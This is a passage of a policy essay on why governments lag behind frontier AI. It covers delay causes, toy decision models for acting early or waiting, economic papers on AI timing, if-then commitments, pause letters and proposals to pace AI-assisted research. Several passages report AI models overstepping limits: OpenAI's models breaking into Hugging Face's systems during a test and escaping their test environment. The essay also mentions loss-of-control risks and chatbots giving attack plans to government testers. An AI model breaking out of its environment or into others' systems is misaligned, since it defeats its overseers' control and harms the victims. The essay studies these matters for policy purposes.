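In September 2026, the New York Times published Satariano and Kang's *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, which is based on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts. The Indian Express also carried the article. Satariano and Kang describe the gap between policymaking and technology as one of the widest ever, and they give several causes of delay that have little to do with how hard people work.

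Some of the delay comes from a lack of experts. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people, and the AI Act's 60-member scientific panel was appointed only in June 2026, nearly two years after the law entered into force. The postponement law calls for the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, puts the budget of the American equivalent, the US government's AI testing centre, at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs.

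Elections can also delay a government's response by making legislators cautious, while a date after which bills die can speed it up. In April 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, read Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview and crossed the House floor to talk to Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI. They quickly drafted a bill requiring safety tests. Some of their colleagues wanted to leave such a technical subject until after the November elections, Satariano and Kang report, and five months later the bill had stalled along with dozens of others. In California, by contrast, lawmakers moved faster because the session was ending.

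Lobbying slows legislation because each objection can lead to another draft. Trahan and Obernolte's bill went through several revisions amid what the article calls intense corporate lobbying. In Europe, France proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models in 2022. Eighteen months later, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. Kraus links the reversal to the rise of the French AI company Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, had warned that high compliance costs could kill the company. The three governments failed to block binding rules, but they reopened the question in the last weeks before the deal.

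The United States also has a dispute over whether federal law should override state law. In 2025, Congress considered banning most state AI laws without replacing them with federal ones. By October 2026, California Attorney General Bonta had opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The dispute makes any federal safety bill harder to pass, because the bill will lose either members who want states to be free to go further or those who want a single national rule.

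Fear of moving first is the cause of delay that depends most directly on competition. On September 4, 2026, senior EU officials met outside Brussels and discussed whether to tighten regulation or whether this would be too costly if other countries didn't follow. They reached no conclusion. President Emmanuel Macron of France had warned in early 2025 that if all the leading companies were American and Chinese, Europe might have the best regulations but "we won't be regulating anything". Many smaller countries are waiting for the United States and China, whose presidents discussed AI in September without agreeing on safety measures.

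It is hard to say how many months each of these causes adds, because the breakdown for the AI Act shows only how long each stage lasted, and lobbying, inexperience and fear of competitors can all affect the same stage. Competition clearly explains part of the delay, but a government with no rivals would still need experts, technical standards and a majority.

### Cases of quick action

Governments do not always take years to consider things, although Darren Jones, a British member of Parliament who worked on technology policy in government, told the New York Times that they "consider things in time scales of years, not weeks or months."

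The law postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules entered into force about eight months after it was proposed and six days before the deadline. In a press release on the *Artificial Intelligence* page of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), a Cypriot minister said the law showed that Europe could act with "unity, ambition and speed". The law was easy to agree on because it relieved companies and national governments of work that neither had finished.

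The same law also contains a new prohibition, which is a better test. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X after sexually explicit images made with its AI tool Grok appeared on the platform. EU lawmakers then added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They agreed on the ban in May, and it took effect on December 2, a little over ten months after the investigation began. The harm was obvious, hardly anyone defended it in public, and a bill that had to pass by August was already moving through the legislature.

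Governments have moved faster still when they didn't need a new law. Within months of ChatGPT's launch, Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce that later became its AI Security Institute, and the United States set up its own institute before the end of 2023. The United States issued its order restricting Anthropic's Fable in June 2026, the same month Anthropic released the model.

Such measures are also easy to reverse. Kraus reports that in 2025 the American institute dropped "safety" from its name and took on the task of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Its British counterpart replaced "safety" with "security" in its name and stopped working on bias.

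Governments are therefore slow mainly when they need new legal powers and a powerful group objects. A rule that slowed frontier development would face both obstacles. But once a government has the powers, it doesn't have to repeat that process. The EU took 63 months to gain the power to question AI developers about safety and less than four weeks to start using it. It could respond to the next problem in weeks or months if the Act covers the problem and the AI Office has enough staff to deal with it.

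### Critics who say institutions are too slow

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at the University of Cambridge and sits on an EU advisory board, told the New York Times that "there are no adults in this room." He doubts that China is racing to superintelligence, so he presumably doesn't see governments' inaction as an unavoidable result of a race.

Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, writes that "the window to control AI is closing". She blames the Trump administration for promising the industry impunity, but argues that Congress would need a new approach under any president. For decades, Congress passed vague laws and left independent agencies to work out the details. The Supreme Court has now let the president dismiss the heads of most such agencies at will and has told judges to stop deferring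 to the agencies' interpretations of the law. An AI law written the same way could therefore take longer to have an effect than earlier laws did. Her proposals include default rules that apply when an agency misses a deadline.

The best evidence for this view would be a serious harm that happened while a measure that could have prevented it had yet to take effect. The Hugging Face incident comes close, because OpenAI's models broke in just before the AI Office gained its powers. But the Act might not have applied to them anyway, and California's law was already in force. Kornbluh also cites a test by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, in which investigators posing as attackers needed less than 12 hours each time to get usable plans for bombings and power-grid attacks from four leading chatbots. This suggests that voluntary safeguards are inadequate, but it doesn't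 show that a faster legislature would have chosen better ones.

A decade in which rules kept arriving late but the harm stayed limited and reversible, as happened with much industrial pollution, would be evidence against the critics' view. By the time anyone could know this, either the critics would have been proved wrong or it would be too late to heed them.

Some experts on the AI Act criticize its design more than its timing. Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the Act who resigned from the Commission in 2024, told the New York Times that the goal had been "to pass the law and think about implementation later". The missing standards support his criticism, since the EU set a compliance date before anyone had specified what compliance required. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement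 did little except give the EU more time. If they are right, passing laws faster could make matters worse. Mazzini's criticism will look weaker if companies can comply once the standards exist, and Raposo's will look weaker if they can comply at a reasonable cost.

### Critics who distrust the industry's urgency

When Dario Amodei proposed mandatory testing and other limits on frontier developers in November 2026, the White House adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, for example by imposing costs that only large firms can afford.

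Vice President JD Vance expressed similar distrust in a speech in Paris in February 2025. He dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that restricting AI could paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. When a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, he said, people should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

Critics can fairly question companies' motives, since companies in the racing models want a common rule for selfish reasons. But the same rule also lowers the risk of catastrophe, so a company's interest in a rule isn't evidence that the rule is bad for everyone else.

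A proposal's details are better evidence of regulatory capture than its supporters' motives. Capture theory predicts rules that weigh more heavily on newcomers, standards written by the leading companies, and inspectors who depend on the companies they inspect. SB 53 fits this theory badly, since its main duties fall on large developers. Cédric O's warning about Mistral fits better, because a young company may be less able than Google to afford compliance. The White House's own Accord fits rather well in one respect, because the companies hire their auditors.

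The industry's lobbying record is harder to interpret. Technology companies helped weaken SB 53 in 2025, which is odd if they wanted strict rules to keep out competitors. But a company might oppose strict rules and welcome mild ones that protect it from something worse. If capture can explain both support and opposition, neither is good evidence for it. A company that backed a rule in public while lobbying in private for an exemption would be stronger evidence of capture, and one that accepted a binding limit and lost its lead as a result would be stronger evidence against it.

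Some of the urgency comes from people who would not profit from it. In 2026 Bonta and attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to act immediately, citing the security incidents at several AI companies. METR accepted no payment for its work at Anthropic and found faster progress than it had expected. Even if Sacks and Vance are entirely right about the companies' motives, the time left to decide could still be running out.

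### Critics who think organisations set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with both groups. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume it will end in superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

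If they are right, governments have more time for many decisions than one would expect from capability scores. A model that could replace a loan officer would change nothing until banks redesigned their procedures, retrained their staff and accepted the legal risk. Postponing the EU's rules on AI in hiring and credit by 16 months would then do limited damage, because those uses would spread slowly.

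METR's findings at Anthropic partly support them. The company's progress sped up far less than its employees' estimates of their own productivity suggested, so something other than the model's ability was probably holding the work back, even at a company with strong reasons to reorganise around AI. But the pace still doubled within about a year, which is fast for an organisation, and it did so in the work that produces the next model.

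Kapoor and colleagues' argument is weakest for harms that don't require anyone to adopt AI. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during a test, before OpenAI had released all of them and without any customer changing its working practices. A criminal with an open-weight model can attack a bank that hasn't reorganised around AI. If most serious harm over the next few years comes through ordinary products and workplaces, Kapoor and colleagues will have been right to put adoption first. A run of damaging attacks within weeks after new capabilities appear would be strong evidence against them.

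Their answer to such attacks is to make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience lengthens C instead of shortening R, since a hospital with well-protected systems can withstand a model that would have crippled it a year earlier. They also want institutions to reform, so they are not defending the present pace of government. But resilience depends on the same organisations they expect to change slowly. A hospital that takes three years to adopt an AI system may also take a long time to replace its vulnerable software, and attackers can adopt new models much faster.

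## Whether to act early or wait for evidence

Governments that need a year or more to bring a rule into force often have to start before anyone knows how serious the danger is. They risk adopting a rule that turns out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for evidence, it may come too late for them to act on.

### A small decision problem

Suppose a danger is real with probability p and would do harm H. A rule against it costs c. A legislature can pass the rule now, or wait for evidence and pass it only if the danger proves real. With probability q, the evidence arrives too late for the legislature to pass the rule.

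If the rule works perfectly, acting now costs c. Waiting costs, on average,

qpH + (1 − q)pc

The first part is the harm a real danger causes when it is too late to adopt the rule. The second is the burden of the rule when the evidence arrives in time and confirms the danger.

If p = 0.1, H = 100 and c = 2 (invented numbers), the expected loss is 2 from acting now and 10q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 9.8q, from waiting, where q is the chance of missing the window. The two are equal when q is 1.8 / 9.8, so acting now is better once q exceeds about 18%.

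That assumes lawmakers can write a good rule before they understand the danger. If the early rule removes only half the harm and nobody can correct it later, acting now costs 2 + 5 = 7, and the threshold rises to 6.8 / 9.8, or about 69%. If lawmakers can correct the rule when the evidence arrives, at a further cost of 2, the threshold is 40%.

| What the early rule does | Acting now is better if q exceeds |
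|---|---|
| Removes all the harm | 0.18 |
| Removes half, and lawmakers can correct it later | 0.40 |
| Removes half, and nobody can correct it | 0.69 |
| Removes a fifth or less, and nobody can correct it | Never |

So urgency strengthens the case for action only if early rules work or lawmakers can revise them. People who agree about urgency can also disagree about p, the probability of the danger. Someone who puts it at 1% expects a harm of 1 and would never accept a burden of 2 to prevent it, however little time is left to act. For someone who puts it at 50%, the threshold for a perfect rule falls to 2%.

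The Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology becomes costlier to control as it becomes entrenched, favours acting early. If a late rule costs 10 instead of 2, the threshold for adopting a perfect rule early drops from 18% to 11%.

Faster progress raises q, but it can also make a rule late even if the legislature starts now. In the running example, the legislature needs 15 months, and the dangerous capability is equally likely to be 12, 24 or 36 months away. If the legislature starts now, it is late in one case out of three, and if it first waits ten months for evidence, it is late in two. With a perfect rule, the expected losses are 5.3 for acting now and 6.7 for waiting. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, they rise to 8.7 and 10. The advantage of acting now hardly changes, because starting immediately is then late in two cases out of three and waiting is late in all three.

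### What economists assume about learning

Most economic work on this choice is about how quickly to use a dangerous technology, rather than when to pass a rule. In these papers, "waiting" means holding the technology back, so it would usually require early regulation.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. In a disaster, some sectors that have switched can't switch back, and a more powerful technology does more damage.

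Society learns simply by watching. If μ is the probability that a disaster will ever happen, and λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, then each quiet year lowers μ according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

If the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and such a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive (λ = 0.05), then 20 years without one lower the probability to about 8%. The best policy is to let the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first and the others follow as confidence in its safety grows.

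In the paper's example, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, but almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. A faster-growing technology will do more damage if it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes a short delay matter less, because more of the technology's value lies in the distant future. But the paper's formula implies that the first sectors should switch sooner with the faster technology, after about 9 years rather than 18. Faster progress is therefore a reason to adopt sooner where mistakes do little damage and later where they do a lot.

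In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-damage sectors adopt freely and bars the rest from adopting until a set date, can improve on having no regulation. Regulators would need to know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) does not include learning. In its fuller model, society decides once whether to use an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but may immediately kill everyone. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, society should accept a risk of up to about 35%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the limit is 4.9%. Wellbeing has a ceiling in this second case, so even infinite consumption would raise the limit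 only to 7.1%.

Longer lives change the answer much more. If AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the 4.9% limit rises to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose value in the model the way extra consumption does.

In Jones's simpler model, if each doubling adds equal wellbeing, society should run the AI for 40 years when the extinction risk is 1% a year, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction overall. At 2% a year, it should not run the AI at all. Nobody can currently tell those two risks apart, so evidence that distinguished them would be extremely valuable. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until safety work has lowered the risk, but doesn't model this. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends the analysis to pauses. Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, and in the corrected version a pause is optimal in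 some cases.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts the deaths that happen while people wait. The paper considers only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, and the paper assumes that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 97%, since even a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, more than the 40 they would otherwise have.

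When delay is possible, the best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk if people launch today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ is the present death rate (1/40 a year) and m₁ is the death rate after success (1/1,400). If the part in square brackets is below 1, the best delay is zero. For a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay |
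|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

If safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. If it improves very quickly, a short wait is enough.

Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress. Researchers can make only limited progress on safety before the dangerous system exists, but once they have it they can probe it, restrict it and use it to help with safety work. Most of the useful delay therefore comes between building the system and deploying it widely, and the best pause there is often a few months or years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When tests can reveal the risk, the best plan is to launch if they go well and wait if they don't, rather than to set a date in advance.

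The three papers differ most in where knowledge comes from:

| Paper | How people learn about the danger | What they can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology | Adoption in some sectors |
| Jones | They don't | Extinction |
| Bostrom | Slowly at first, then quickly once the system exists | Extinction, and deaths during the delay |

If people learn about the dangers simply as time passes, slowing the technology means they will know more when it reaches each level of danger. If they need access to the dangerous system to learn, slowing down early teaches them little and may use up their willingness to pause later. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might help people learn, so they suggest experiments in a few sectors.

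Recent experience supports Bostrom's view of learning more than it supports the idea that time is enough. Anthropic saw Claude Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour only when staff used the model, and both Anthropic and OpenAI learned things from the security failures of summer 2026 that years of discussion hadn't revealed. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, which is a serious problem for a plan that relies on studying a finished system safely before deployment. Competition is another problem because, as Bostrom acknowledges, current leads are only a few months, which leaves a developer little room to pause alone.

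Much of the criticism of Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about whose interests it counts. When he posted it online, Bostrom warned that deciding on the best timeline overall would require factors the paper leaves out, including the interests of future generations. In the online discussion, one participant called the paper's standpoint obviously unfit for decisions by society. Someone replied that voters and governments already give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush towards superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper's formula recommends short delays mainly because it weighs 1,400 years of life with superintelligence against 40 without it. A reader who doubts that superintelligence would bring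 such long lives, or who gives weight to the unborn, has little reason to accept that the delays should be so short.

### Amodei's move from transparency to binding tests

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, described how his view on whether to act early or wait had changed. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it couldn't tell what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might therefore have imposed pointless duties and missed the main dangers.

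Amodei says this had already happened with Anthropic's own safety policy. When the company fixed a list of requirements for future models, those that mattered little could end up taking 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. Changing a law is much harder than rewriting a company policy. A law with the same flaws would be the early rule in the decision problem that removes little of the harm and that nobody can correct.

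Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws imposed little burden and were meant to produce evidence for better-targeted rules later. By June 2026, Amodei thought Mythos Preview had proved the risks were real. He called for outside testing of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed. He wanted to hold off on stricter measures, like those used for nuclear materials, until the danger required them.

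One objection is that this sequence took too long. Amodei worries that governments' first steps are "at least a year out of step" with AI. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes him telling the Senate in July 2023 that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release. He was asking for more than transparency from the start, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's account of why transparency was the right approach in those years. A legislature that had started in July 2023 and needed 15 months would have had a testing rule in October 2024, a year and a half before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

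The transparency laws also had little time to work. SB 53 had been in force for only three months when Anthropic announced the model that changed Amodei's mind, and the RAISE Act was not yet in force. Most of the decisive evidence came from building a dangerous model. Two years earlier, in *The Pause Letter*, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, had criticised even careful companies for experimenting until a model was plainly dangerous and only then considering a pause (Aguirre, 2024).

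But an earlier law might have required tests for the wrong dangers. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei stressed biological attacks, while the danger that convinced him in 2026 was hacking. A law that gave an agency the power to require tests and to change which ones it required would have avoided much of this problem. The objection that Amodei waited too long is therefore stronger against delaying that power than against delaying the detailed requirements.

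Others think it is still too early for binding rules. Amodei's argument about rigid lists also applies to his own list of four dangers. When he wrote the essay, he thought only the cyber danger had arrived. He wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. He was therefore asking for binding tests partly on the basis of forecasts, which he had thought unwise in 2024. Evidence of the autonomy risk came within weeks, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July. The biological case still depends more on forecasts.

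Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, gives a more general reason for waiting. He finds that in many situations, tools that apply after harm occurs, especially liability, work better than advance restrictions. Liability lets people learn from use while still giving companies a reason to be careful. It suits harms that a court can trace and a company can pay for, but offers little protection against a catastrophe too large for any company to compensate. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack will partly test whether liability works for frontier AI.

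### If-then commitments

A company or government can decide in advance what it will do if certain evidence appears, which is a middle course between writing detailed rules now and waiting for certainty. In this kind of if-then commitment, a company names a dangerous capability, tests for it, and promises specific safeguards if a model has it. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, from October 2024, describes the company's safety policy in these terms. The policy's safeguards become stricter as models pass defined levels of capability, which avoids unnecessary requirements for weaker models.

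This changes the costs in the decision problem. Suppose that preparing the tests and safeguards costs 0.5 now, and that the full cost of 2 is incurred only if the danger is real. Let m be the chance that the commitment fails when needed, because the tests miss the capability or the company breaks its promise. The expected cost is 0.5 + 0.2(1 − m) + 10m, or 0.7 + 9.8m. This is less than 2, the cost of a perfect early rule, if m is below about 13%. So if lawmakers know how to write a good mandatory rule, it can be better than a commitment that usually works.

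In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky (2024) argues for publishing these commitments before they are ready. The argument starts from how little anyone knows. To manage the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons properly, people would need to know which steps an AI could help with, how much it would help different kinds of attacker, and which safeguards would stop them. There are no past cases to study. Karnofsky writes that good risk management took decades to develop in other industries.

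If risk management will take decades to mature, holding back either AI or regulation until then is not very attractive, though some people argue for one or the other. Karnofsky proposes that companies develop safety policies as they develop software, by releasing a rough version, finding out what goes wrong and improving it. Google DeepMind called its 2024 framework "exploratory" and expected it to change. Karnofsky asks critics to worry less about a framework's lack of rigour and more about whether the company revises it often and resolves its open questions. Policymakers should encourage this process instead of choosing between detailed regulation and waiting.

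Companies have revised their commitments since. OpenAI added its clause about less careful rivals and later began rewriting its framework because of Astra, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Karnofsky's test of frequent revision can't distinguish these changes from progress. A company can weaken a promise because it has learned that the promise was badly designed or because keeping it has become burdensome, and it can call either reason learning. The freedom to revise makes an early commitment less risky to adopt, but it also raises m, since the company can remove the promise just before it would bind. Still, both companies held back a dangerous model in 2026, so the preparation may have been useful even where the written commitments were weak.

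Triggers also depend on measurement. A company and its outside evaluator can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, as the dispute over whether Anthropic's research had doubled in speed showed. Someone without a stake in the answer has to decide, and a voluntary framework doesn't ensure that.

Anthropic wrote in 2024 that its policy was a prototype for regulation, not a replacement, and warned that companies could declare weak safeguards. A law can specify who sets the trigger and who checks it while leaving the technical details open to change. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock similarly argue that if transformative AI is possible, governments should now build the capacity to respond and keep their options open, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about it. This capacity lets governments respond faster once evidence arrives, without requiring anyone to guess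 the right rule in advance.

### Warnings with dates attached

People have been saying for years that time is short, and some of the dates they gave have passed. The best-known warning is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 22, 2023), an open letter that more than 30,000 people signed. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly.

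The letter called for a pause of at least six months, during which companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules. It did not predict a catastrophe within that time. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer". The organisers hoped that the pause would create the political will for it.

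No general pause followed. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, listed congressional hearings, White House meetings and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law as developments since the letter. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed it, said that no new laws had passed. By the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre had added an executive order by President Biden, a declaration by 28 countries and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act, but he thought the companies had, if anything, sped up.

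Marcus noted in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic* that OpenAI's Sam Altman had told the Senate in May 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so for six months. The model the letter mainly targeted may therefore have been on hold anyway, for reasons Altman didn't give. The absence of a disaster in those months is almost no evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had gone ahead at full speed.

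The organisers wrote that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That would be a poor assumption for a pause today, because the best Chinese open-weight model is now about three months behind the best public American ones.

Other warnings did include forecasts. In July 2023, Amodei told the Senate that extrapolating AI progress two to three years ahead suggested a "substantial risk" that AI would let many more people carry out large biological attacks. According to the U.S. Senate record, one senator understood several witnesses to mean that the most severe biological dangers might be two years away. Three years after his testimony, Amodei was still writing that biological risks might soon follow the cyber ones, so his forecast looks somewhat early even by his own account. But he was forecasting a risk, and the absence of an attack doesn't prove that the risk was small.

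Anthropic's forecast for hacking was more accurate. In October 2024, the company recalled warning roughly a year earlier that frontier models might pose real cyber and weapons risks within two to three years, or between about late 2025 and late 2026. Mythos Preview arrived within that period, in April 2026.

The same article urged governments to act within eighteen months because the window for preventing risks in advance was "closing fast". That gave them until the end of April 2026. By then California had a transparency law in force and New York had adopted one, but the EU couldn't yet enforce its rules for general-purpose models, and Congress had passed no national safety requirements. The deadline was fairly accurate for keeping Mythos-level hacking out of general circulation, since Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. But governments can still regulate the next generation of models, so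 the deadline was wrong if it meant that later action would be useless.

How much a quiet period should reassure people depends on how soon the disaster was expected. Suppose someone starts with a 20% belief that a disaster is coming. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, three quiet years lower that belief to about 18% if the disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, but to about 5% if it would take two. People who warn of disaster very soon should therefore lose credibility quickly when nothing happens, but a few quiet years hardly test warnings of a slower danger.

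Even this calculation assumes that each safe year is equally informative. If the danger comes from capabilities that no model had in 2023, three safe years with weaker models provide little evidence about stronger ones.

Bostrom describes two ways a push for a pause could backfire politically: people may decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one, or an ignored call may discredit those who made it when no catastrophe follows. The 2023 letter doesn't seem to have had that effect so far, since several heads of leading AI companies supported a slowdown themselves in September 2026. The Future of Life Institute has nevertheless stopped relying on a fixed period. In its 2025 statement on superintelligence, it asks for a ban until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that development will be safe. Like the companies' commitments, this is an if-then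 rule, but it has the opposite default, since the companies continue until tests show danger.

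## Measures meant to buy time or speed up the response

A government that expects to be late can try to lengthen C, the time until the decision window closes, or shorten R, its own response time. In the faster case of the running example, the legislature misses the deadline by 2.4 months. That gap would close if developers reached the dangerous capability 2.4 months later or the legislature acted that much sooner. Most proposals made in the second half of 2026 aim to lengthen C or shorten R, and the most discussed come from people who work at AI companies.

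### The July letter

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face and another company. The letter is one sentence long, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. It asks Washington to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

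Counts of the signatories differ because people kept signing. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 on the first day, and the programmer Willison (2026) gave 1,324 on August 2. The signatories all worked at companies building frontier models and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

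The letter asked for the means to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) puts it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Despite CNN's headline, it didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. It is mainly a proposal to shorten R, since governments could slow development sooner if the tools already existed. The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without this groundwork, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

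Dean Ball of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, says that he and most of the signatories he knows want only a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Suppose a dangerous capability is 12.6 months away at today's pace and AI is about to make research four times as fast. Limiting the speedup to a factor of two would extend the time left from 3.2 months to 6.3, but that is still half the time available at today's pace.

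### Amodei's September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12), Amodei (2026) went further than the letter and called for slower progress now. One reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the July incident had shown what badly aligned models could do together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

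Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn enough from today's models that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom similarly argues that most of the useful learning happens once a dangerous system exists.

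The essay proposes three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first. He wrote that some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that the third step could include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

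Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the call the same day, but no company publicly postponed a named model because of it. Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models, saying they meant to moderate the pace rather than stop, as Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

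Releases are a slightly unfair test because a model released in October may have finished training before the call. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic announced its six-week training delay the same day. OpenAI did not give the length of its pause or name the models, so outsiders cannot work out how much the pause will delay any capability.

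### A wait between one model and the next

Alongside Anthropic's delay, Amodei published a second essay outlining a law for frontier developers. The proposal's most original element is a waiting period that would slow AI-assisted research without stopping it.

The wait would begin when a company had a frontier model much more capable than its predecessors. For the first 60 to 90 days, the company could not use that model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, but could use it for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which limits the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

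Anthropic is trying a shorter delay. It applies to models that advance the frontier and lasts 14 days from the end of training, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). During that time, staff may use the model for safety and security research if the company has found it safe enough for internal use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei concedes 14 days is far less than he wants the law to require, but says even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. The company may lengthen the delay.

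A 60-day wait doesn't delay the next model by 60 days, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. What they lose is the extra speed the new one would have given them. If the new model makes research k times as fast as the old one does, the work done during a wait of W days would otherwise have taken W/k days, so the delay is

W × (1 − 1/k)

| How much the new model speeds up research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
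|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The speedups in the table are hypothetical, but METR's findings suggest that Anthropic is now closer to the top row. METR estimated the company's total speedup over about a year at 1.9 times, and several models contributed to it. A single new model probably adds much less than a doubling, so Anthropic's 14 days may set it back only two or three days per model.

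The wait slows a company more as AI takes over more of the research. If each model made research ten times as fast, each wait would delay the company by nearly its full length. If each model had to help build the next, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, no matter how fast the models worked, while a 14-day wait would allow 26 and hardly limit development.

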